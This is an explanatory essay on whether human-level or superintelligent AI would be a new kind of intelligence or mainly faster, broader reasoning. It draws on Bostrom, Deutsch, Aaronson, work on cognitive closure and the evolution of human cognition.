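# Would human-level AI lead to a new kind of intelligence, or mainly to better reasoning and search?

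## What would make an intelligence new in kind?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a system that far exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. Many researchers who expect AGI also expect superintelligence to follow eventually, but they disagree about what it would be like. Some expect a mind as far beyond ours as ours is beyond an ape's. Others expect something closer to very good human reasoning, but faster, with more memory and drawing on far more reading than any person could do.

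According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, coined the term AGI in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel, without knowing of earlier work by Mark Gubrud. Writers still differ on which human the machine has to match. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) takes a well-educated adult as the standard and applies the kinds of cognitive tests that psychologists use on people. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, take the median human on most cognitive tasks. They add that current models already beat people in many respects, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many things from the start. In practice, whether a system counts as "human level" depends on the tasks it does worst.

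The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every domain that matters to us. That excludes a program that excels only at Go. Bostrom's earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* also excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

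Genewein and colleagues set a stricter standard. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. It must do so on virtually all tasks and in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could spend the ten years building a superintelligence and use it to solve the problem.

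This bar is entirely about performance, and it is based on a measure of intelligence by Legg and Marcus Hutter, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. On that measure, intelligence is a continuum, with AGI at one point and superintelligence well beyond it. A difference in kind has no obvious place on a continuum, so anyone who believes in one has to say what it consists of.

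### How current models work

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, describes how developers build today's models in stages. In pre-training, a neural network (layers of simple connected units) processes billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. A language model predicts the next word. In an example from The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…", "deserved" should get a high probability and "grapes" a very low one. When the prediction is poor, the training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections. In post-training, developers reward outputs that people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, answers that a checker can confirm. Reasoning models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Given a riddle about something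 that sits dry until it drowns, a model that didn't write out these steps answered "sugar cube". A reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and correctly chose the coffee bean. To turn a model into an agent, developers add software that gives it memory, a web browser and access to a computer, so that it can plan, act, check the result and try again.

Both views can find support in this training recipe. Pre-training trains a model on what humans have already written, which suggests a machine that thinks with human concepts. But rewards for checkable answers favour whatever works, whether or not any person ever thought that way.

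### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A *speed superintelligence* does everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. His example, quoted in Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), is a software copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, since four hours at that speed equal about four and a half years of thinking without sleep. At a million times, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day.

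A *collective superintelligence* is a very large number of smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of anything that exists now. Bostrom imagined MegaEarth, a planet with our communication technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once, none necessarily smarter than people who have already lived.

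The third form, *quality superintelligence*, is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom illustrated it by comparing humans with other animals and by describing conditions such as congenital amusia. People with amusia cannot hum or recognise a simple tune, though their minds work normally in most other ways. So some human talents depend on special circuitry that general processing power does not replace. There may therefore be talents that no human has, and a machine with them would differ from us roughly as a musician differs from someone who cannot hear a melody.

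Critics say this definition is circular, since it explains a superior kind of intelligence as being much smarter. *machine learning futures 6* (2016), a review of the book, objects that Bostrom never defines intelligence at all, and *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* finds three different conceptions of it in his argument. Bostrom himself conceded that quality is a murky concept. The criticism seems fair. Amusia and the animal comparisons show that minds can differ in quality below the normal human level, which is some reason to think they could also differ above it, but they don't show what the difference would be.

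Drawing on the study of algorithms, readers of the book have proposed a better way to tell speed from quality, which is to compare how long each task takes before and after the improvement. A mind that becomes *k* times faster does every task in 1/*k* of the time, whereas a mind that gets a better method saves more time on some tasks than on others, and some tasks that were infeasible become easy.

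Trying every combination in a puzzle with 100 yes-or-no choices takes 2^100 steps, or about 10^30. A machine that does a billion steps a second would need about 40 trillion years, and one a million times faster would still need 40 million years. But if someone found a method that takes only 100^3 steps, the slower machine would finish in a thousandth of a second.

The distinction between faster thinking and better thinking is real but blurry at the edges. A faster mind has more time to look for better methods, so speed can improve quality. Repeating an experiment reduces the error rate, which looks like better thinking but is only more of it. Humans also find better methods without becoming a different kind of creature, as when calculus let them solve many problems they couldn't before. To count as more than a fast human with good textbooks, a machine would have to differ from humans in its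 ability to come up with procedures rather than carry them out.

### Reach, comprehension and mechanism

Asking what exactly would be new is more helpful than asking about "quality". At least three things could be new, and a machine could have one without the others.

One test is *reach*, meaning that the machine solves problems no human group could solve in any feasible time. Bostrom observed that any form of superintelligence could eventually build the other forms, and that if humans can build one, our indirect reach is the same as theirs. The test is therefore only interesting for direct reach, which is what people can do without first making something smarter than themselves. (The DeepMind team's rule about 2010 technology also excludes this indirect route.) A machine could still pass through speed alone, since a mind that took only ordinary human steps, but a million times faster, would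 solve many problems that no human group could finish. Success would be more telling on the problems that Bostrom thought might need quality superintelligence, which have so many interdependent parts that nobody can split up the work or check one step at a time.

A second, much more demanding test is *comprehension*. A machine passes if it has ideas that nobody could explain to us, however patient the teacher and however long the lesson. It is easy to think a machine has passed when it hasn't. For example, it might produce a correct proof ten million pages long, which no mathematician will ever read in full, but each page might be ordinary. An idea that nobody has explained yet doesn't count either. The physicist David Deutsch argues that no idea is beyond us in this way, because human minds are already universal explainers.

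A machine's intelligence could also be new in its *mechanism*, meaning that it uses a mental operation we lack. Bats meet this criterion in a small way, since they perceive by sonar and we don't. Yet engineers understand echolocation well enough to build it into submarines, so a mechanism we lack need not produce anything we can't understand. It may not be an advantage either. Genewein and colleagues discuss an argument by Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, that humans form deep models and abstractions because we have so little bandwidth. We think a great deal but can take in or pass on very little, so we have to compress. A machine without that bottleneck might form very different abstractions, or might never learn to form any. Genewein and colleagues reply that training on human data does seem to give models some grasp of human abstractions, but they leave open whether that is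 enough.

Of the three tests, comprehension matters most for the comparison with apes. A chimpanzee watching an engineer can't understand the work, even with more time. If a machine passed only the test of reach, people could still study its results and learn from them, as chess players learn from chess programs.

### The two accounts

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave a classic statement of the new-in-kind account in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He separated "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running at a higher speed, from "strong superhumanity", which would be something more. He asked of a dog's mind sped up enormously: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" Presumably it would not, and perhaps speed alone would not make a human mind strongly superhuman either. It would be surprising if human minds were the best kind possible,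 since evolution built our brains under tight limits of size and energy, for purposes that did not include philosophy or particle physics. Bostrom suggested that our slow progress on the old problems of philosophy might come from a cortex unsuited to the work. On this account, machines would eventually have concepts and ways of thinking that we could no more acquire than a dog could acquire ours.

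According to the recombination view, AGI would mainly extend human reasoning by searching further and connecting more of what people already know. Its defenders can point out that much discovery already works this way, and that even a very clever thinker can't learn facts about the world by reasoning alone. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* makes the second point by contrasting chess with other tasks. In chess the rules are simple and both players see everything, so better algorithms and more computing power always help. In translating a document, inventing a technology or running an organisation, knowledge counts for at least as much. *5 More Mistakes About AI* similarly argues that organisations often gain from AI now by adopting a method early, "not by possessing a fundamentally new kind of intelligence". That claim is about today's tools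 and their users, so it doesn't settle what later machines will do. AGI could still have large effects under the recombination view. A tireless reasoner that had read every paper in every field and could run as a million copies might transform science even if a person could follow all of its thoughts.

### Kind, height and suddenness

People who argue about superintelligence tend to conflate three questions, namely whether the new intelligence would be different in kind, how far it would surpass us, and how suddenly it would arrive. Vinge answers all three together in his essay. He says the change would be comparable to the rise of humankind, would leave us far behind, and might come "in the blink of an eye". It would happen through what the mathematician I. J. Good had called an "intelligence explosion", in which each machine designs a better one.

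But the answer to one of these questions doesn't determine the answers to the others. MegaEarth would be far more capable than our civilisation, though everyone on it would be an ordinary human being. A machine with one talent unlike any human's and otherwise mediocre abilities would be new in kind but not very capable overall. If a laboratory's systems went from poor to human level in a single training run, the jump would be sudden, but the resulting system might think much as a typical person does.

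Suddenness also comes in degrees. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) contrasts a soft takeoff, which takes years and might have a disputed beginning and end, with a hard takeoff, which is over in a very short time. Bostrom's scale runs from minutes, hours or days, through months or years, to decades or centuries. A mind utterly unlike ours could emerge over decades or centuries, in steps so small that nobody could say which year it became incomprehensible.

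Evidence on one of these questions often doesn't help answer the others. Scores on standard tests can help show whether AI is improving suddenly, if they start to climb faster, or how far it surpasses people, if they go well beyond the best human's. To find out whether an intelligence is new in kind, someone has to examine its work to see whether people can follow it and whether they could have reached the same results by their own steps.

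## Can humans in principle understand anything a machine could?

The astronomer Martin Rees speculated that some aspects of reality might be beyond the capacity of our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. If he is right, a machine could have ideas that no teacher could get across to us. David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, disagrees. He argues in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* that human understanding has no limit.

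Deutsch replies that Rees could mean one of two things by "capacity". If Rees means speed and memory, computers can make up for what we lack, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. Or Rees could mean that we would never understand some truths, however much speed and memory we added. Deutsch regards that as a claim that the world cannot be explained, which he thinks is little better than belief in the supernatural.

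The second half of this argument needs more support. If one machine can explain a truth to another, that truth is explicable and not supernatural, even if no human could follow the explanation. Rees could accept that everything has an explanation and still doubt that humans can understand every explanation. Deutsch therefore needs a positive reason to think they can, and he finds one in the theory of computation.

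### The argument from universality

Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, needs only a few sentences for the core of the argument, and he went through it at more length when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in *David Deutsch*. Together with the book, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A general-purpose computer can emulate anything a physical object does, given enough time and memory. Brains are physical objects, so thinking is a form of computation.
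2. Human brains are general-purpose computers.
3. So the only limits on which computations we can do, compared with a machine, are speed and memory.
4. Technology can give people as much speed and memory as any machine has.
5. To understand something is to have a good explanation of it. Humans already have a fully general ability to create explanations, and no higher ability exists.
6. So an AGI could not understand anything that humans are inherently unable to understand.

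The first four steps are about hardware, and the fifth is about software. The first step comes from physics. In an essay published by the Oxford Martin School (2012), Deutsch argues that the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics. He therefore rejects the objection that the computer is just another metaphor for the mind, like earlier technologies such as steam engines and telegraphs.

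The fifth step depends on what Deutsch calls the "jump to universality". *Book Review*, a long summary of *The Beginning of Infinity*, explains this with number systems. The ancient Greek system couldn't express numbers above a certain size. Tally marks have no such limit, but large numbers take too many marks to be practical. Hindu-Arabic numerals can express every whole number with only ten symbols and a rule about position. A modest change in design produced a system that covers its whole domain, so no later system can express more whole numbers. Deutsch thinks universal systems also have to be digital, because digital systems correct small errors that would otherwise pile up until the results were useless.

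Deutsch thinks our ancestors made a similar jump when they became able to create explanations. He thinks a good explanation accounts for what we observe and is hard to vary. The theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold is testable, but it is a bad explanation because nothing in it explains why the dose isn't two kilograms. Deutsch argues that explaining is a general procedure, so no mind could explain more things than we can. He concludes that artificial scientists will never "wield concepts or arguments that humans are inherently incapable of understanding". In his view, an AGI would be a person, with the same range as other people. It might still achieve far more than most of us, since he thinks one exceptionally creative human can already be thousands of times as productive as most.

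The book is more tentative about this than its conclusion suggests. Deutsch calls it a guess that every true AI would be a general-purpose explainer, and he concedes that there might be other levels of universality. He also uses the term AGI more strictly than most people do. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he thinks nobody can test for AGI as they would test software, because people are general in that they choose their own motivations. By that standard, a machine that outperformed every scientist might still not be an AGI. But the hardware half of the argument applies to any computer, whether or not it is a person.

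### Why computing power has a ceiling

In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reaches a similar view with a shorter argument. He grants that superintelligent machines may one day exist, but doubts that they would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs or snails. If that were plausible, he says, we might also expect machines that outclass Turing machines as thoroughly as Turing machines outclass finite automata, and we know that this second expectation is mistaken.

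A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It reads a string of symbols one at a time, and each symbol moves it from one state to another according to a fixed rule. Its final state determines whether it outputs yes or no. Brackets match in (()()) but not in (())), and a finite automaton cannot check this if the nesting can go to any depth.

To see why, suppose an automaton with 1,000 states could check whether brackets match. We give it one opening bracket and record the state it ends in, then reset it and repeat with two brackets, three, and so on up to 1,001. There are more trials than states, so at least two trials must end in the same state. Suppose those are the ones with 40 and 700 brackets. If we add 40 closing brackets to both, the first string matches and the second doesn't. But the automaton was in the same state each time and then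 read the same symbols, so it gives the same answer to both, and one of those answers is wrong. The same proof works for any finite number of states.

A Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936, has a finite set of rules too, but it can also write on an unlimited tape and go back to what it wrote. This lets it easily check whether brackets match. It moves right to the first closing bracket, crosses it out, moves left to the nearest opening bracket that it hasn't crossed out, crosses that out too, and repeats. If this crosses out every bracket as part of a pair, the brackets match.

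There are machines in between. An automaton with one stack (a pile of symbols where it can reach only the top one) can match brackets, but it can't check whether a string consists of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s and then the same number of *c*'s. With two stacks it can do that and everything else a Turing machine can. A third stack, extra tapes or the memory chips in a laptop may make it faster, but they don't let it compute anything more. This is the ceiling that Aaronson has in mind. Turing showed that a single machine can read a description of any other machine and imitate it step by step, so any machine powerful enough to do that can do whatever the others can, though perhaps more slowly.

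Aaronson says that somebody who thought at 10,000 times our clock rate would be very impressive, but that we could still understand the history such people made if we played it in "extreme slow motion".

The ceiling depends on physics as well as mathematics. Mathematicians can define "oracle" machines that solve problems no Turing machine can solve, such as determining whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Nobody knows how to build one, but if the laws of physics allowed it, such a device might compute things that we couldn't compute with any amount of paper. This wouldn't affect an AI that runs on ordinary computer chips, since a Turing machine can simulate those chips.

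### Brains are finite

Taken literally, the claim that human brains are universal computers is false. A Turing machine needs unlimited memory, but a brain has a limited number of neurons, so on its own it is a very large finite automaton. Its memory limits show up even in ordinary language. Most people have to stop and work out "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", which nests only three clauses, and nearly everyone would be lost with six.

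Deutsch can reply that laptops are finite too, as any AGI will be. They count as universal because we can add memory when we need it. People can also add memory, by writing things down. Anyone who keeps a running count on paper, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket, can check nesting to any depth. Turing modelled his machine on a human clerk working with paper. So the argument needs only a small correction, which is that the universal computer is a person with a supply of paper.

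Time is a bigger problem. A person who carried out one step every second of a 120-year life would complete about 3.8 billion steps. A computer running at a billion steps per second does that many in about four seconds. In Aaronson's slow motion, one day of thought by a mind 10,000 times faster than ours would take us about 27 years to replay, and one year of it would take 10,000 years.

We can usually understand an idea without repeating all the thinking that led to it. Students learn in a term what took mathematicians centuries to work out, because they can skip the dead ends. If a machine's discoveries also have short explanations, its speed need not stop us from understanding them.

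But the theory of universality doesn't guarantee that every truth worth knowing can be reached by a short argument. Logicians can use a technique of Kurt Gödel's to write a sentence of arithmetic that amounts to "this sentence has no proof shorter than 10^100 symbols". If it did have a short proof, it would be false, and the axioms would have proved a falsehood. So if the axioms are sound, the sentence is true. It also has a proof, which consists of checking all the shorter candidates one by one, but that proof is too long for anyone to read. The argument I just gave is short because it assumes that the axioms are sound, which the axioms themselves can't prove. So a truth with only enormous proofs in one system can have a short proof in a stronger one, but the stronger system also has truths with only enormous proofs.

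### Carrying out steps is not understanding them

If we had unlimited time, someone could work through a superintelligence's program by hand and get all the same outputs. Would that person understand what the superintelligence understands?

Humans presumably could not understand everything a machine could. Even a very simple machine can be universal. Some universal Turing machines have only four states and six symbols, and with enough tape and the right program, such a machine could emulate Einstein, but nobody would say that it understands relativity. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with his Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following a rulebook. The usual reply, which may well be right, is that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. But then a person who emulates a superintelligence with pencil and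 paper is in the same position as the man, with no idea what is going on even though there is understanding somewhere in the system.

Deutsch doesn't really disagree. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if somebody could make the intricate changes to its neurons needed to install the program. In his view, apes have more or less adequate hardware and understand no physics because they lack the right software. But if he is right about apes, we need a reason to think that we aren't in the same position relative to some other possible mind. Adequate hardware can't be the reason, since apes have that too. His argument therefore depends on the claim that human software already includes the most general ability to explain that is possible.

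Unlike the claim about computers, this one has not been proved. Turing's exact definition of computation made it possible to prove that one machine can imitate all the others, but nobody has defined explanation exactly enough to prove that one explainer can follow all the others. There is reason for caution, because a system can be universal in one domain and fail in the next. Ten digits and a rule about position are enough to write any whole number, but mathematicians had to extend the notation to write fractions, and extend it again for the square root of minus one. People who knew only whole numbers would find it very hard to notice the limits of their notation.

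But the gap between computing and understanding also supports Deutsch's view, because people can understand a process they could never carry out. He and the mathematician Richard Jozsa devised one of the first quantum algorithms, which determines whether a hidden function always gives the same answer or gives 0 for exactly half of its inputs and 1 for the rest. With 100-bit inputs, an ordinary computer may have to evaluate the function more than 2^99 times to be certain, while a quantum computer needs to evaluate it only once. Nobody could do that many evaluations by hand, but the proof that the algorithm works takes about a page, and students learn it. So we might understand a machine quite well even if it did things we could never do.

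### What speed cannot buy

In the interview, Deutsch mentions a limit on his own argument, which is that there are many problems like the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities) that we couldn't solve in the age of the universe. How much would extra speed help with these?

Thinking faster often helps very little. Suppose a host has to seat *n* guests at two tables so that no two enemies sit together. Each guest can go to either table, so there are 2^*n* arrangements. A mind that tries every arrangement, and has time for 2^40 of them, can handle 40 guests. If it becomes 10,000 times faster, it can try about 2^53.3 arrangements in the same time, since 10,000 is about 2^13.3. That is enough for 53 guests, only 13 more than before.

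A much better method is to seat one guest at the first table. All of that guest's enemies must then sit at the second, all of their enemies at the first, and so on. If this ever puts two enemies together, no seating plan exists. When there are no more enemies to seat, the method starts again with any guest who is still standing. A hundred guests can have at most 4,950 feuds between them, so the method takes a few thousand steps, compared with about 10^30 for trying every arrangement. A slow mind that knows this method would therefore easily beat a fast one working through them all.

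Such tricks aren't always available. With three tables the method fails, because each enemy now has two tables to choose from, so the next move is no longer forced.

Anyone can follow the two-table method once somebody has explained it. The universality argument is about whether humans can follow such methods, and has much less bearing on who finds them. In principle, humans could find any method by writing out every possible computer program in order of length and testing each one, but a 1,000-bit program comes after about 2^1000 shorter ones, so this is impractical. If a machine were much better than we are at coming up with methods, it would solve problems that no group of humans ever would, and Deutsch could still be right that we'd understand the solutions afterwards.

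### Cognitive closure

Philosophers who think some truths are closed to us usually start from biology. *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) describes their views and responds to them. Colin McGinn, who coined the term "cognitive closure", defines a type of mind as closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to understanding that theory. The linguist Noam Chomsky considers it a truism that humans have such limits, since our capacity to do science is a biological endowment like any other. He calls the questions beyond that capacity "mysteries".

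McGinn thinks human understanding is limited because it works by breaking things into simple elements and finding the laws by which those elements combine. This works well for molecules, but he thinks no combination of brain parts could make consciousness intelligible to us in this way. Consciousness would still have a natural explanation, but one unavailable to minds like ours, a possibility that Deutsch's dilemma leaves out.

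Even if McGinn is right about humans, a machine wouldn't necessarily do better. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that every finite cognitive system has a built-in structure that limits what it can think, and he dismissed the idea of an unbounded mind as incoherent. Scientific American's *Is science infinite?* reports that Rees also suspects that perhaps neither brains nor electronic machines can know everything about themselves. In the same article, John Horgan predicts that superintelligent machines would be baffled by their own existence too. On these views, humans and machines might each understand some things that the other didn't.

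Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn confuses having a correct theory with grasping it intuitively. He argues that we can never have the true theory of consciousness because thinking about consciousness bewilders us, but a correct theory could bewilder us too. Boudry and colleagues give the example of a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube. Mathematicians know that it has 16 corners, 32 edges and 24 square faces, though probably none of them can picture it as they picture a cube. Similarly, physicists use quantum mechanics to make extremely accurate predictions, yet Richard Feynman thought it safe to say that nobody understood it.

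Boudry and colleagues also object that McGinn and Chomsky consider only a single brain without any help. Just as instruments let us detect ultraviolet light that our eyes miss, writing extends our memory, mathematics lets us reason about things we can't imagine, and large groups of scientists know things that no member knows in full, such as all the details behind the discovery of the Higgs boson. Boudry and colleagues imagine that alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago might well have reported that humans, whose brains evolved among medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, would never understand curved space-time. We now do, even though our biology has hardly changed since then. If science does have a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect progress to get slower and more expensive but never quite stop. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, likewise thinks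 we aren't justified in concluding that parts of the world are closed to us just because biology constrains science.

This is a strong reply to anyone who claims to know that a particular question is beyond us. To know that, McGinn would have to rule out every combination of tools that anyone might ever invent, and he would need to know a good deal about the supposedly unknowable answer. But the history of science is weaker evidence for optimism than it looks, because we can only list the questions that people managed to ask. If there were ideas no human could form, nobody would have noticed they were missing, and our history would look just as successful.

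The distinction between having a theory and grasping it also allows for a machine that understands more than we do. Boudry and colleagues accept that some day perhaps nobody will be able to grasp certain scientific theories. A machine might picture those theories as easily as we picture a cube. People may then be in the position they are in now with the machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks establish the result without explaining it.

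### Are humans fully general?

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy rejects the idea that humans are universal. In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), he defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. By this definition, a single task that some machine can learn but no human can is enough to show that humans are not general.

Yampolskiy takes one possible example of a human limit from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. If a surgeon cut a newborn baby's optic nerve and rejoined its roughly one million fibres in a random order, all the information would still arrive. But LeCun is confident that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because our visual system relies on neighbouring fibres carrying neighbouring parts of the picture. Other examples come from the AI researcher François Chollet. When people have to find the *longest* route through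 a set of cities instead of the shortest, they do worse than the crude rule of always going to the farthest city next. They also can't multiply ten-digit numbers in their heads or handle four dimensions. Yampolskiy adds things that AI could already do in 2020, such as estimating from a photograph of someone's retina whether they smoke.

Yampolskiy and Deutsch can both be right, because these are failures of skill, not of understanding. A person can multiply ten-digit numbers on paper. The mathematicians who can't picture a tesseract can still count its faces. Engineers could use a computer to work out how the scrambled eye's fibres were originally arranged. Neighbouring points in a picture usually have similar brightness, so fibres whose signals tend to rise and fall together were probably neighbours before the operation. People can understand this method, even though knowing it wouldn't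 help anyone see better.

Yampolskiy has a good way of showing that a limit matters in practice, which is to estimate how fast an average person can learn a task and check whether 120 years would be enough. If a person would need longer, and a computer can learn the task in seconds, then calling humans universal learners means little in practice.

Yampolskiy is less convincing when he draws the larger conclusion that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, and that this settles the debate over how suddenly superintelligence would arrive. This follows only because he defines AGI as a system that can learn anything learnable, which is a far higher standard than matching a typical person and perhaps too high for any machine. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no search method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. Yampolskiy thinks an AI could escape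 this by choosing among many algorithms, but a program that chooses among algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the theorems still apply. They matter less for the problems our universe contains, which are far from a random selection, but then a mind can be general enough for this universe without being able to learn everything.

### Could people keep up by augmenting themselves?

When critics raise limits of speed and memory, Deutsch replies that people can remove those limits. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking. He says the same about specialised brain circuits, even if some insight required a piece of brain that a person lacked. That piece would be connected to the rest of the brain by electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device that produced the same signals would work equally well.

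Patel doubted that expanding human brains would be so easy, and also asked about differences between people today. More than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a national literacy survey, and he asked whether they could all learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could. Except in cases of brain damage, he attributes such differences to culture and interest, as when someone would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Patel pointed out that identical twins who grow up in different families still have very similar IQ scores, which is hard to explain by culture and interest. Deutsch suggested that parents might be responding to some trait of the children that nobody has measured. Patel's explanation, that people differ in cognitive ability partly for physical reasons, seems much simpler. It doesn't refute universality, since slow learners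 might eventually understand the same things. But if ordinary physical differences between brains greatly affect what people understand in a lifetime, then larger differences between brains and machines could have a much larger effect.

Even if augmentation works perfectly, it changes the question. A brain with a small implant is still recognisably somebody's brain, but if the implant does 99.99% of the thinking, it is hard to say that a human has understood the machine's idea rather than become a machine that understands it. Yampolskiy expects the human part of such a combination to be a useless bottleneck. The problem resembles Bostrom's point about indirect reach. If we count what humans could do after turning themselves into superintelligences, then of course humans can understand whatever a superintelligence can.

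### How much universality settles

Universality rules out the most literal version of the claim that superintelligence would be a new kind of intelligence. An AI running on ordinary chips can't compute anything that a person with unlimited time and paper couldn't. Aaronson is therefore right to reject the comparison with finite automata as a model for the future.

But the comparison with apes doesn't depend on what can be computed in unlimited time. If an ape's brain could run a human mind, as Deutsch believes, then apes and humans are on the same side of the threshold Turing discovered, yet they still differ enormously in what they understand. Deutsch's argument therefore needs a second threshold, between minds that can create explanations and minds that can't, with no further threshold above it. That could be true, and the range of things people have explained is some evidence for it, but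 it is a hypothesis about minds that the mathematics of computation can't settle. Such a threshold is known to have been crossed only once, during the evolution of our species.

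## What does the step from apes to humans show?

Humans and chimpanzees shared the same ancestors about six million years ago. Humans have since built nuclear weapons and walked on the Moon, while chimpanzees survive mostly where people leave their forests standing. Yet our brains are only three or four times the size of theirs. If such a modest change gave one species control of the planet, perhaps another could give machines control and put them as far above us as we are above chimpanzees.

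Yudkowsky (2013) developed this argument in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI. He points out that natural selection is very inefficient because it relies on random mutations and can't plan ahead. It still kept improving our ancestors' brains, and he sees no sign that each improvement took ten times as long as the one before. So he sees no reason to expect minds to suddenly become much harder to improve just above the human level, especially since engineers can plan ahead.

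The step from apes to humans is evidence for a new kind of intelligence only if it was a change in kind and a similar change could happen again. Both claims are controversial.

### A bigger brain or a better one?

Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between apes and humans comes from how our brains work rather than their size. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly. So if early hominids had only needed brains four times larger, he argues, evolution would probably have produced them in much less than five million years.

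He also infers from the growth of hominid brains that better methods of thinking must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation had allowed it to do the same work with 19%, and extra thinking had little value, the brain should have shrunk instead of growing, which would have left more energy for the immune system. Economists know a similar effect from lighting, where more efficient lamps can lead people to spend more on light in total.

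The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who counted neurons in the brains of many species, concluded that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, with about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain its size. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) adds that even the prefrontal cortex, which scientists once thought was qualitatively different in humans, seems mostly to be a larger version of the chimpanzee's. This makes a radically new design less likely, but it doesn't rule out better methods, since two brains with the same number of neurons can be wired differently.

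I don't think the slow growth of the brain tells us much about whether size was enough. Each increase in brain size had to be useful enough to justify the extra food it required, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Yudkowsky doubts that the birth canal was a hard limit, because Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do. But some people already have brains 25% larger than average without being superintelligent, so an increase of that size isn't enough by itself.

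### Did humans gain a new ability?

Charles Darwin held that the difference between human and animal minds was "one of degree and not of kind". *Darwin's mistake* (Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli, 2008) argues that he was wrong. An ape can learn that two cups are the same shape, which is a relation between objects. Seeing that a dog is to a doghouse as a bird is to a birdhouse requires comparing two relations. The paper argues that humans are much better at this higher-order reasoning, and at doing it systematically, because our minds come much closer to a "physical symbol system". Such a system builds structures out of symbols and transforms them by rules, as a computer does.

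If that is right, one new ability could explain a great deal, because algebra, law and metaphor all depend on noticing that one set of relations matches another. Penn and colleagues find the gap in nearly every area of thinking, and they believe it is too deep for language or culture alone to explain.

*Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), a commentary on their work, replies that the gap looks like a break only because every closely related hominid has died out. If *Homo erectus* and the Neanderthals were still alive, we might see a gradual progression from apes to humans. The commentary also calls it premature to conclude that a single trait explains all the differences. The point about extinction is a good one, but it mainly concerns whether the change was sudden, and apes and humans can still differ in kind even if the change was gradual.

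In another commentary, *Taking symbols for granted?*, Lupyan (2008) asks whether the gap comes from external symbol systems. Some experiments with apes fit this suggestion. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that chimpanzees that had learned tokens for "same" and "different" found it easier to compare relations, and that children under about four also tend to need such labels. Some crows and their relatives can pass simple tests of comparing relations too. So a strict version of the claim, that no other animal can reason about relations between relations, is probably false, though no ape has come close to learning algebra.

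### How a difference of degree could become one of kind

Cantlon and Piantadosi instead attribute the difference between apes and humans to humans' greater capacity to process information. They define capacity as the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between systems such as memory, attention and learning. They reject "silver bullet" theories, which pick out one special ability, because language, mathematics, tool use and social life are too different for one specialised ability to explain them all.

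Much of Cantlon and Piantadosi's evidence comes from tasks so simple that no special human instinct should help. In one, the animal sees three wooden objects and has to tip over the odd one out to find food. Monkeys took 3,508 trials to reach 90% accuracy and chimpanzees took 2,208. Children aged three to five needed 203 on average, and six-year-olds needed 96. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the children's advantage partly to instruction and partly to a faster underlying rate of learning. On a memory test, pigeons forget about three times as fast as monkeys, and monkeys forget about three times as fast as humans.

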